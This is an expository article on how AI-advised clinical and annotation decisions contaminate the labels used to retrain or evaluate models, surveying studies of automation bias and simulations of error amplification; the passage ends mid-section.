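# Feedback loops when AI-advised human decisions become training labels

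## How an advised decision becomes a training label

A machine-learning model learns from examples that each come with a correct answer, called a label. To train a model to find skin cancer in images of tissue, for example, developers collect thousands of slides that pathologists have already diagnosed and adjust the model until its output matches the diagnoses. Once the model is in use, a pathologist sees its prediction, decides the case and records the decision. These records look just like the original training data and accumulate every day, so the developers have good reason to train the next version on them or to check the current version against them. But because the pathologist saw the prediction before deciding, the next version learns some of the previous version's output as the correct answer.

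In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to it as input. Such a loop can form wherever people make decisions with a model's help and someone records the decisions. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, list content moderation, medical diagnosis and hiring among the areas where people already make decisions with a model's help.

### The loop step by step

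Take a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for a suspicious nodule.

1. The model processes the image and outputs a prediction, *m*: nodule or no nodule.
2. The radiologist sees *m*, studies the image and decides. This is the advised decision, *d*.
3. The hospital's system stores *d* with the image.
4. Some time later a developer gathers the stored cases and treats each *d* as the correct answer. From then on *d* is an advised label. The developer may retrain the model on such labels, test it against them, or both.
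5. The updated model goes into service, and the radiologist sees its prediction on the next X-ray.

The hospital's record usually lacks the unaided decision, *u*, which is what the radiologist would have decided without seeing *m*. It often also lacks the true answer, *y*, which is whether the nodule is there, regardless of whether anyone finds out. Much of the literature calls *y* the ground truth.

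The adoption rate, *a*, is the share of cases in which the expert adopts the model's prediction instead of using their own judgement. In the simplest description, the decision *d* equals the model's prediction *m* in these cases and the expert's own judgement *u* in the rest. With *a* = 0.4, 400 of every 1,000 stored labels are model predictions recorded as a doctor's decisions. Label contamination is the presence of the model's influence in the labels, and the incumbent model is the one whose predictions the experts saw when they made their decisions. A single adoption rate is a simplification, because an expert may defer more on hard cases, or may settle between *m* and *u* when the answer is a measurement rather than a yes or no.

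Sühr and colleagues put the loop into formal terms. Time runs in periods. In each one a firm deploys a model, experts decide with its help, and the firm then fits the next model to their decisions. In the notation above, the firm picks the model that minimises

E[ℓ(*m*ₜ, *d*ₜ₋₁)],

the average distance ℓ between the new model's predictions and the advised decisions of the period before. The true answer *y* does not occur in the expression. The firm typically also evaluates the model by how well it matches those same decisions, as Sühr and colleagues point out, so a mistake that doctors and model share costs the model nothing in training and nothing in testing.

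Ordinary practice records only the final decision, *d*, but an interface can record more. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked high-school students to diagnose knee X-rays. The screen showed the model's prediction only after the student had committed to a first diagnosis and a confidence rating, and the student then gave a final answer. Each case therefore recorded the student's unaided diagnosis *u*, the model's prediction *m* and the final answer *d*.

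### False positives, AUC and the reference standard

Most models output a score, and developers choose a threshold above which the score counts as positive. Here are seven invented cases with the threshold at 0.5.

| Case | True answer *y* | Model's score | Prediction *m* | Unaided decision *u* | Advised decision *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.9 | positive | positive | positive |
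| B | positive | 0.7 | positive | negative | positive |
| C | negative | 0.6 | positive | negative | positive |
| D | positive | 0.4 | negative | positive | positive |
| E | negative | 0.3 | negative | negative | negative |
| F | negative | 0.2 | negative | negative | negative |
| G | negative | 0.1 | negative | negative | negative |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the model calls positive. Four cases are truly negative (C, E, F and G) and the model calls one of them positive, so the FPR is 25%. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs, and the positive case scores higher in all but one (D against C), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike the FPR, the AUC does not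 depend on the threshold.

Adoption can be detected only where *m* and *u* differ, which is in B, C and D. The expert followed the model in B and C but did not in D. Following the model caught a case the expert would have missed in B and produced a false alarm in C.

Both measures need a source of correct answers, called the reference standard. If the tester has no access to *y* and uses *d* instead, case C counts as positive and the model's false alarm becomes a correct call. The model calls none of the remaining negatives (E, F and G) positive, so the FPR drops to zero. All twelve pairs are now in the right order, so the AUC is 1. One swayed decision out of seven causes both changes, with no change to the model.

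The knee X-ray study is a real case in which the conclusions changed with the reference standard, although the problem was older labels rather than advised ones. The 50 images came from a public repository, and the model matched the repository's labels on 70% of them. Measured against those labels, the model's help raised the accuracy of 51 students with no medical training from 60.4% to 65.3%. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two radiology residents regrade the images. This panel judged 23 of them indeterminate, and on the other 27 the gain was smaller, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and not statistically significant. The model had also been trained on labels from the repository, so when the model and the repository made the same error, a student who followed the model was scored as correct.

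It is less clear how much weight the new panel deserves. Before discussion, its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale, and Baltay and colleagues present the panel's grades as a competing reference, not a proven improvement. The estimated effects are also fairly close (odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16), so the result may have lost significance partly because the set of images was smaller.

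### Why developers retrain, and why on expert decisions

A model can lose accuracy without being changed if the data it receives in use differs from the data developers built it on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes the causes of this mismatch, called dataset shift. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Gentrification may bring in patients with a different pattern of disease. A celebrity's diagnosis may lead far more people to get checked for a rare condition, which changes the rate at which doctors diagnose it.

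The usual answer is to update the model on recent data. Updates range from occasional repairs to what Hatherley calls continuous updating, in which new cases are added to the model's training data as part of daily work. Updating does not guarantee improvement, and Hatherley cites research in which adding training data lowered overall accuracy or worsened performance for the worst-served subgroup. Still, continuous updating requires a continuous supply of labels, and it is hard to see what could provide one in a hospital other than the decisions clinicians already make.

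Better labels exist for some cases, but they cost more or come later. Establishing a correct diagnosis can take several specialists, as Sühr and colleagues note, or a long follow-up of the patient. In some fields even specialists disagree. Requa, Godard and colleagues (2022), in *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms*, cite earlier work in which agreement among skin pathologists on melanocytic lesions, the group that includes moles and melanomas, was as low as 25%. Developers therefore use the decision that somebody has already made and paid for. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of how to run machine learning in healthcare, describes clinicians' decisions as critical input for better future versions, but adds that retraining on them can amplify errors and raise false positives.

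### Documented pipelines

PathologyWatch, a company with its own pathology laboratory, built Mihm Diagnostic Assist, a program that detects five kinds of skin lesion on digitised slides. In the design that Requa and colleagues published in November 2022, a pathologist reviews the case in a web viewer and gives feedback on the program's result. For each slide, an export module then writes out the program's prediction, the labels from a primary and a secondary dermatopathologist, and a flag for any mismatch. The purpose is a "continuous feedback loop for ongoing AI updates and releases".

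The viewer hides the program's result until the pathologist opens a menu, so a careful pathologist can decide first and look afterwards. But the exported fields that Requa and colleagues name do not include whether the menu was open when the pathologist decided, so unaided and advised decisions would look the same in a file with only those fields.

The paper reports a round of retraining in which the program's output became training material, under human checks. The program first learned from 2,188 slides with hand-drawn outlines, then drew its own outlines on slides from a pool of 5,161 taken from daily work. Two dermatopathologists had independently assigned each slide's diagnosis. Slides where the program had missed a lesion were taken out of the automatic process for human review. The paper reports no results from retraining on the exported feedback.

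Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues at Ohio State University had described a similar loop in *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* in February 2020. In their system, a radiologist opens a scan, sees the model's marks, and can add, edit or delete them. A training server periodically collects the new scans with their edited marks and retrains the model, and the updated model replaces the old one. Every result is tagged with the model version that produced it, so researchers can later tell which model influenced a label. Review is optional, so an unedited mark may be one that a radiologist approved or one that no radiologist looked at. A training server that cannot tell them apart will train the model on both.

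Dikici and colleagues' test case was a model that finds brain metastases, tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body, on MRI scans. With the model set to catch 90% of true metastases, false positives fell from 14.2 per patient with 93 annotated exams to 9.78 with 155 and 9.12 with 217. They simulated the deployment on past exams and report no retraining in live use. The results are good evidence that more annotated exams helped this model, but they don't show how a live loop would behave over many rounds.

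Other groups have built parts of the same machinery:

- *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* covers a tool in routine use. Radiologists could press "agree" or "disagree", and their answers went to the developer, who also updated the model during the study. The answers served as a rough measure of agreement, which is a more modest role than that of a training label.
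- In *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* the rule is more direct. When the model's outline of a structure differs from the clinician's by more than a set amount, the clinician's corrected outline joins the retraining set.
- *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists* concerns a model that spots implanted devices on chest X-rays, and lists repeated retraining in clinical use as the next phase of work.

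Clinicians want a feedback channel too. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, all daily users of chest X-ray models, and 10 AI specialists. The radiologists described feedback as a "must-have". They wanted to mark outputs right or wrong and show where the error was, especially for recurring mistakes, such as a nipple shadow or a monitoring lead that the model mistook for disease. One specialist wanted feedback "every time they use the system", as long as it took almost no effort.

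These are only requests, but they bear on what a future pipeline would collect. A single click to approve an output already on the screen is about as clear an example of an advised label as one could design. Several of the radiologists said that they read the film and form a preliminary diagnosis before they consult the model. In those cases an unaided decision exists for a few seconds, but a system that stores only the final answer does not record it.

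### Three ways a model can affect its future labels

In all of these pipelines, the model can influence the judgement that becomes the label. That influence is the main subject here, but a model can also affect its future labels in other ways, which need different remedies.

An AI's advice can prompt an action that changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital alarm predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the staff give antibiotics early enough to prevent it. The record then shows an alarm and a patient who never had sepsis. A developer who trains the next model on that record trains it to rate similar patients as low risk.

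A model's advice can also affect which cases get a label. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates models that predict the results of laboratory tests. If clinicians skip the test whenever the model makes a confident prediction, those cases never get a result, and the developer can check the model only on the others.

When a model's advice sways a judgement, the label can be checked again later, because the advice doesn't change the condition being judged. In Sühr and colleagues' framework, the model changes the quality of the doctor's diagnosis while the patient's true condition stays the same. A second pathologist can therefore examine the same slide without the model. This kind of check isn't possible when the advice changes the outcome itself. If a sepsis patient received antibiotics on a model's advice, nobody can observe what would have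 happened without them.

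## How displayed predictions change what experts record

If an expert accepted every correct prediction and rejected every wrong one, none of the wrong predictions would enter the record, even if the expert agreed with the model most of the time. The effect on later training depends more on which predictions experts accept than on how many. It also depends on whether they still record findings the model missed.

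### What the overall adoption rate hides

Suppose a model is right on a share *q* of cases. Experts adopt its correct predictions at a rate *r* and its wrong ones at a rate *w*. The overall adoption rate is then

*a* = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*,

and the share of stored labels that repeat one of the model's mistakes is (1 − *q*) × *w*. The same *a* can go with very different values of *w*. Here are three invented groups of experts, all using a model that is right on 80 of 100 cases.

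| Group | Correct predictions adopted (*r*) | Wrong predictions adopted (*w*) | Overall adoption (*a*) | Model's mistakes among 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 50% | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 16 |

A developer who logs only how often experts press "accept" gets 80% from all three groups.

The adoption rate also leaves out whatever the model missed. If a model marks three of the four nodules on a scan and the radiologist approves those three without adding the fourth, the adoption rate is 100%, and the fourth nodule enters the training data as normal tissue.

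Most studies count how often experts accept the model's prediction, which includes cases where the expert would have given the same answer alone. Such agreement is less common when the prediction is wrong, because the expert would have to make the same mistake independently. To separate the model's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway, researchers need a comparison group that works on the same cases without the model.

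### Clinicians who caught wrong codes but added less

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, measured all of these rates with 18 people with clinical training. Four had finished medical school and the others were third- or fourth-year students. They marked each phrase in hospital notes that named a clinical concept and assigned it one of more than 400,000 codes. This takes judgement because "MS", for example, can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis or a medical student.

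In the main session, people were randomly assigned to start from either unannotated notes or notes with pre-filled suggestions, which they could accept with one click. The suggestions covered 76% of the phrases that a complete annotation should contain, and 85% of the suggested codes were correct.

People accepted over 99% of correct suggestions. Without suggestions, the median person got 86% of the same items right, so people would have chosen most of those codes anyway. When the suggested code was wrong, the median person accepted it unchanged 17% of the time. With these rates, the formula gives an overall adoption rate of about 87%, and two to three of every 100 suggested codes are stored as mistakes. If people had accepted 87% of right and wrong codes alike, 13 of every 100 would have been stored as mistakes.

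Individual results varied widely around the median, with one person accepting 8% of the wrong codes and another accepting 58%. Skill did not explain this difference, since in an earlier session the person who accepted 58% had scored above average for their group and the person who accepted 8% had scored below it. Many of the mistaken acceptances looked like snap judgements. For example, ten people accepted the code "persistence", which stands for mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Levy and colleagues also gave one group flags that showed whether the software was confident in a code, but the flags made no noticeable difference.

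People were worse at rejecting a suggestion when the marked phrase itself was wrong. One group received extra suggestions on phrases that nobody should have marked, such as the word "sister", and kept a third of them on average.

The suggestions had the largest effect on what people added themselves. Among the phrases the software had left blank, the median person with suggestions marked 58%, compared with 74% for people without them. For compound terms, the figures were 31% and 64%. Everyone in the suggestion groups had annotated other notes without suggestions in the earlier session. Compared with that session, they marked 12% fewer such phrases on average, while people without suggestions marked 4% more. In the exit survey, everyone in the suggestion groups said the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining phrases.

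Only three people worked without suggestions in the main session, so the 74% is a rough figure. Comparing each person with their own earlier work is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how able those three were. The session was also a laboratory exercise where careless annotations harmed nobody, and Levy and colleagues think people might take more care in real work.

The advised notes were slightly more complete overall, because the suggestions covered phrases that people working alone sometimes overlooked. That helps anyone who only wants to search the notes. But the remaining gaps are a problem for a developer who wants to retrain the software, because they are phrases the software missed, which are the ones it most needs in its training data.

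### Where wrong suggestions get through

In the earlier session, when a person highlighted a phrase, the software listed ten candidate codes without pre-filling anything, and the person could pick one or search the vocabulary. For one group, Levy and colleagues removed the correct code from the list for a quarter of the phrases that were not simple word matches.

When the software had no good code, people in this group usually noticed, and searched 82% of the time. When the researchers had removed a code that the software would normally have offered, people searched only 73% of the time. They found and correctly coded 53% of these phrases, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some chose a close but incorrect code, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. People had learned where the software tended to fail and were less careful elsewhere. That is a sensible way to divide attention,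 but it makes people most likely to accept a wrong suggestion on the kind of case that the model usually gets right.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on what makes people accept wrong suggestions. They recruited 2,784 people from an online platform for paid tasks and showed each ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers by hand, so they knew which were wrong. The paper calls accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection (*w* in the notation above) and rejecting a correct one overcorrection (1 − *r*).

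How easily people could see an error made the biggest difference. They caught 82% of the values with wrong digits and about 77% of the values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. The same people, in the same session, therefore had a *w* of 18% for wrong digits and 69% for errors involving definitions. Correct suggestions could also be hard to recognize. Only 21% of participants accepted one that was right for reasons that took specialist knowledge to see.

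Effort mattered too, though less. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong, so they accepted more of the AI's errors and rejected fewer of its correct answers. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, with no difference once the analysis took other factors into account. A project that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in accepted errors. Many clinical interfaces also make disagreeing more work, because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing means redrawing an outline or writing a reason.

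About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but accepted fewer wrong ones, and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. The researchers also randomly assigned whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether participants were offered a small bonus for being in the most accurate tenth. Neither had a clear effect.

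The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can show that one version of the task leads people to accept more errors than another, but not how many errors they would have made alone.

### Two studies that found little cause for concern

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 social science students sorted German tweets into four classes: unrelated to the government's pandemic measures, neutral about them, supportive, or critical. (The lead author is not the Beck of *Bias in the Loop*.) Seven students worked without suggestions, and seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last seven saw the same model's suggestions in a first round, and in a second round each worked with a copy that kept retraining on that student's own answers.

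Sixty of the tweets each student labelled came from the experts' set, so the researchers could compare the students' labels with the experts'. The students without suggestions agreed with the experts on 71% of these tweets, those with the fixed model on 91%, and those with the retrained model on 83%. The students with suggestions also agreed more with each other. Since the students were new to the task, they may have learned something from the model.

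But the suggestions on the scored tweets matched the experts' answer 97% of the time in the fixed-model group and 94% in the other. The model had been trained on the same set of tweets, and it was right about 68% of the time on tweets it had not seen. Only two to four of the 60 scored tweets came with a wrong suggestion, so the gain from 71% to 91% almost entirely measures *r* and gives almost no information about *w*.

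For the remaining tweets, the researchers checked whether students accepted more suggestions over time. The acceptance rate barely changed between the first and second rounds, going from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained one. Beck and colleagues concluded that the students had stayed critical. A steady rate can't establish that, because students who accepted errors from the start would produce one too. The better evidence is that students often overruled the model. In the fixed-model group, they changed "neutral" to "unrelated" 99 times, for instance on a tweet about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip, where the word "measures" had probably caused the model's error. These errors were easy to spot. Nobody knows how many harder ones the students accepted, because these tweets had no expert labels.

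The retrained model was a more direct concern, since a student who accepts its errors trains it to repeat them. The researchers saw no general trend in that direction. Some students accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted to them, while others accepted nearly all. The researchers removed the labels of one student in this group who had accepted almost every suggestion in under a second each. A hospital or moderation team that doesn't record how long each decision took would have kept those labels.

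*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) studied nine experts, five in medicine and four in teaching. The experts read short texts in which university students explained how they had diagnosed a fictional patient or a fictional pupil's behavioural problem, and marked the steps of the reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. The task is hard even for experts, who agreed with one another only moderately. Five of the nine saw a model's suggestions and were told to accept one only if they would have marked the same thing themselves. They accepted a little over half of the suggestions.

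Schulz and colleagues looked for bias by measuring how closely each group's labels matched the model's output, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before anyone saw suggestions, the two groups matched the model about equally well. Whenever the first group had suggestions, its agreement with the model was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than the other group's, in both medicine and teaching. They judged this difference negligible, mainly because an expert with suggestions agreed with an expert without them as well as two experts without them agreed with each other.

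This is a reasonable judgement for a one-off dataset that would otherwise have taken much longer to build, but it is less reassuring for a feedback loop. When experts already disagree a good deal, comparing their labels can easily miss a modest lean towards the model's answer. Ordinary disagreements also partly cancel out over thousands of labels because they go in different directions, while this lean does not. A majority vote may not remove it either, because in medicine three of the five experts had seen suggestions.

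### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Levy and colleagues planted wrong suggestions and counted how many people accepted them. The tweet study scored people mostly on tweets with correct suggestions, and Schulz and colleagues measured agreement with the model, whether or not the model was right. If all of them had measured *w*, their conclusions might have been closer.

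A model's influence on experts is harder to measure when the labels are subjective. A wrong digit in an emissions table is clearly an error, but where one step of an argument ends and the next begins is partly a matter of opinion. An expert who adopts the model's boundary has therefore not clearly made a mistake, and the model's influence won't show up in accuracy scores. I expect contamination to be hardest to detect in the fields where experts disagree most, such as the grading of moles and melanomas.

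These studies cannot show whether experts resist wrong advice better than novices, because each used one kind of participant on one kind of task. The tweet study cites earlier work reporting that they do. Among Levy and colleagues' clinicians, skill did not predict who accepted wrong suggestions, but 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate connection.

The interface matters in ways that are easier to test. Levy and colleagues found that people searched sensibly when the software offered a list of codes, but overlooked things when it filled in the page for them. They caution that a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a slide shows cancer, may work differently, because people facing a list know that it covers only some of the possibilities. People's beliefs about the source of the advice also matter. Glickman and Sharot (2024) provide some of the best evidence for this in *How human–AI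 feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, with an experiment designed mainly to test whether a model's influence lasts beyond the case on which people saw its advice.

### Influence on decisions made without advice

An expert who decides without seeing the model's prediction can still carry over habits from earlier cases where they saw one. If so, an unaided decision by an expert who uses the model every day is not fully independent of it.

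Glickman and Sharot tested 1,401 people across all their experiments. In the main one, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were in fact sadder. The researchers trained a model on the slightly lopsided answers of 50 people, and it classified 65% of the groups as sad. Another 50 people then did 150 trials alone, followed by 300 in which they answered, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own.

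These participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the model disagreed with them, and 11% of the time when they knew the disagreement came from another person. When the disagreeing answer came from a person but was labeled "AI", they changed theirs 32% of the time. When it came from the model but was labeled "human", they changed theirs 17% of the time.

On each trial, participants gave a first answer before they saw the model's answer for the same faces. They had called 49.9% of the groups sad when working alone. With the model, their first answers were "sad" for 56.3% of groups overall, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They could not have copied these answers from the model, so they must have learned the tendency to answer "sad" from earlier trials. People who worked with a human partner showed no such increase, which makes tiredness or boredom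 an unlikely explanation.

A second experiment showed that the influence can also help. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, working in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one whose estimates were about 25 points too high on average, and one that was erratic but not biased. They again gave their own estimate first. With the correct algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their own estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points above the truth. The two effects were equally large relative to participants' starting points, but participants believed that the correct algorithm had influenced them more. A clinical model that is right on most cases and wrong on a few would presumably improve its users' judgments overall while also leading them to adopt its mistakes.

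In both of these experiments, participants kept seeing the model's answers on every trial, after giving their own. A third experiment came closer to removing the model. One hundred people looked at photographs of six people of different race and gender and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew White men 85% of the time, and repeated the first task. The share who picked the White man rose from 32% to 38%, while a comparison group that had looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish how long such effects last.

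*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people did a simulated diagnostic task with advice from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the advice was removed. The participants, about 200 in each experiment according to *Scientific American*, were not medical experts.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 medical students. The students looked at images of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. The correct diagnosis depended only on which colour was in the majority. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw an AI's advice on the first 60 samples, and the other half worked alone. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and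 60% light. None of these errors came in the first ten samples, so that an early mistake would not put students off the advice. All the students then classified 25 new samples without help.

The students who had seen the AI's advice made more errors on the 40/60 samples than the other students, both while the advice was shown and after it was removed. They may have learned to call a sample positive whenever they were unsure, because the AI gave that diagnosis to every sample where the colours were close to balanced. This was correct for samples that were 60% dark and 40% light, but wrong for those with the opposite mix. A student who picked up this habit would repeat the AI's mistakes without having to remember specific cases.

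Random assignment makes this good evidence that the advice caused the errors. It is much less clear how far the result applies to practising doctors. The students were about 20 years old, had never heard of the disease, and got no feedback on their answers, so they had little basis for questioning the AI. A radiologist has years of training and sometimes learns later from a biopsy that a reading was wrong. The students also judged the unaided samples right after the advised ones, so the experiment cannot show whether the habit would have lasted until the next day. On the other hand, the students saw 60 pieces of advice, and a radiologist may see that many in a day.

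Warning people in advance that an AI makes mistakes seems to reduce the bias they adopt from it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports this effect in three further experiments in a medical setting. Levy and colleagues' confidence flags had no such effect, but they were attached to single codes and did not give this general explanation beforehand.

### Loss of skill

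Experts may also get worse at a task they no longer do alone. Vicente and colleagues mention this risk, along with the risk that trainees never acquire the skill. Loss of skill would add errors of all kinds and make the labels noisier. An inherited bias instead leads experts to repeat the model's errors even when they decide unaided, so a test against those decisions will count some of the model's mistakes as correct.

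None of the experiments above measures loss of skill directly. Levy and colleagues' clinicians added fewer phrases of their own while suggestions were on the screen, but they may have returned to their old standard when they next worked without them. In the medical student experiment, those who worked alone got more practice in judging for themselves, which could explain part of the later gap between the groups. The excess errors were on the type of sample that the AI got wrong, though, which fits a learned bias better than a general lack of practice. Motivation may suffer as well. *Bias in the Loop* cites work from 2025 in which people performed better with an AI's help but were more bored and less motivated once they went back to working alone.

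The two kinds of influence can fade at different speeds, or not at all. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, experts went through two phases without suggestions. In teaching, the lean towards the model almost disappeared (0.02 and then 0.00 on the agreement scale). In medicine, it was 0.07 and then 0.04. Each group had only two or three people, so this difference may be due to chance.

Hospitals could check their own records for a loss of skill by comparing how many lesions their doctors found before the model arrived with how many they now find without it. A drop would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not identify the cause. The patients may have changed, new doctors may have joined, or staff may now switch the model off mainly for unusual cases. To separate a loss of skill from these other explanations, a hospital would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without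 the model for some months, then test all of them on the same cases without it.

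## What retraining on advised decisions does to a model's errors

When an expert accepts a wrong prediction, the mistake at first affects one record, but retraining can spread it to other cases. How far it spreads depends on how many mistakes enter the labels, which cases they affect, and how the developer updates the model.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. Its false positive rate is 0.2, so it raises 180 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients. The doctors would have judged every case correctly on their own, but they accept half of the false alarms, so 90 healthy patients are recorded as ill. Together with the 100 patients who are ill, this gives 190 positive labels, and the apparent prevalence (the share of patients recorded as ill) rises from 10% to 19%. The 90 wrong labels are 9% of all labels and 47% of the positive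 ones.

The wrong labels all fall on patients the model flagged. If it also caught 80 of the 100 ill patients, it flagged 260 people, of whom 31% were ill but 65% were labeled ill in the stored records. A model retrained on those records will estimate the risk of illness in similar patients at about twice the true rate. It may also flag a healthy patient who scored just below the old threshold, because she resembles patients just above it and her score rises with theirs.

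Developers often respond by moving the threshold. Suppose the hospital requires an FPR of 20%, and the developer adjusts the threshold after each update until the measured FPR is 20% again. The records now contain 810 healthy patients instead of 900, so a measured FPR of 20% means 162 recorded false alarms. The model also flags the 90 mislabelled patients, who no longer count as false alarms. It therefore flags 252 of the 900 healthy patients, a true FPR of 28%.

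The table continues this procedure with 1,000 new patients per update, assuming that the developer uses only the newest labels and that the model always ranks patients in the same order.

| Updates | True FPR, half of false alarms adopted | True FPR, all adopted | FPR according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| 3 | 32% | 59% | 20% |

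Since the ranking never changes, the AUC measured against the true answers stays the same in every row.

### A simulation on intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. The model predicted which patients would die, and about 10% did. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the illness, and the patient may die as a result. The recorded death then makes the wrong prediction look correct. Only these false positives change labels in the simulation, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies if the model predicted survival.

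It runs as follows:

1. The researchers train a first model and choose a threshold that gives a set FPR, such as 0.2.
2. The model predicts the outcome for each patient in the next batch of records.
3. Wherever the model predicts death for a patient who survived, the program changes the stored label to "died" with probability γ, the trust level. All other labels stay correct.
4. The program updates the model on the stored labels.
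5. It resets the threshold so that the FPR on the original training data and the new batch together returns to the set value, according to the stored labels. Then it goes back to step 2.

The trust level γ corresponds to *w*, the rate at which experts adopt wrong predictions, but covers only false positives. At γ = 1, every false positive becomes a training label.

In the palliative-care story, the advice changes the outcome itself, because the patient really dies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, calls this an outcome feedback loop. But the program only edits a label, and it would make the same edit if a doctor had accepted a false alarm and recorded it. The results therefore also apply to advised labels.

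### What happened to the simulated models

In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the records so that changes in patients or treatment over the years could not affect the result. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements, on 10% of the records and updated it on another 70%. On the remaining patients, whose labels were intact, the FPR kept rising over about 50 updates while the AUC stayed level. The updates had moved the boundary between "will die" and "will survive" towards the healthier patients but hardly changed how the model ranked patients by risk. The predicted probabilities also became less accurate. When the researchers left the threshold fixed instead of resetting it, the loop did more damage.

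Doctors who receive the alarms would notice this deterioration, but a developer who compares model versions by AUC would not. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the false positive rate. This helps only if the developer has some correct labels, because the rate calculated from the contaminated records in the 1,000-patient example stays at 20%.

The AUC does not always stay level. In another experiment, the researchers kept the records in order of time and used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They compared three models:

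- one that they updated every year on correct labels;
- one that they updated every year on labels altered by the loop;
- one that they trained on the records of 1996 and 1997 and never updated.

The model updated with correct labels had a much higher AUC than the one that was never updated, but the model updated with altered labels had a lower AUC than either. A hospital in this position loses accuracy if it leaves its model alone, and loses more if it updates the model on altered labels.

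The rise in FPR also depended on how the model was updated. It was fastest with a single small adjustment on the newest batch, and slowest with methods that kept the original training data. The original labels date from before the model was in use, so the model could not have influenced them. With the loop running, refitting the model each year on only the past year's records was among the worst methods. Earlier research on data from the same hospital had recommended it because it adapted fastest after the hospital changed its records software in 2008.

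The rise was slower when the simulated clinicians trusted the model less, and even moderate scepticism helped. The researchers tested full trust and trust levels from 0.5 to 0.9. Varying the clinicians' own false alarm rate from 1% to 20% made little difference.

In another version of the simulation, clinicians adjusted their trust as the model changed, with γ equal to one minus the model's latest FPR. This helped with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, but not with random forests. The clinicians judged the model by its FPR on the original training data. With random forests, the threshold rose quickly to meet the target on newer records, which lowered the FPR on the old ones, so trust went up. Real doctors could make a similar mistake if their confidence came from a test on old cases.

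### Error amplification and the choices that affect it

Two years later, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, gave the problem its name. Error amplification is the deterioration of a model that developers update on labels its own errors have corrupted. Eventually the model predicts its own earlier outputs instead of the true answer. Writing 1 for positive and 0 for negative, their rule for the stored label is:

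- *d* = 1 if *y* = 1;
- *d* = 1 if *y* = 0, *m* = 1, and a random draw with probability *p* succeeds;
- *d* = 0 otherwise.

Here *p* combines the chance that people follow a wrong prediction with the chance that following it changes the record. This definition leaves out correct predictions that look wrong later because people acted on them, such as a sepsis alarm that leads to successful treatment.

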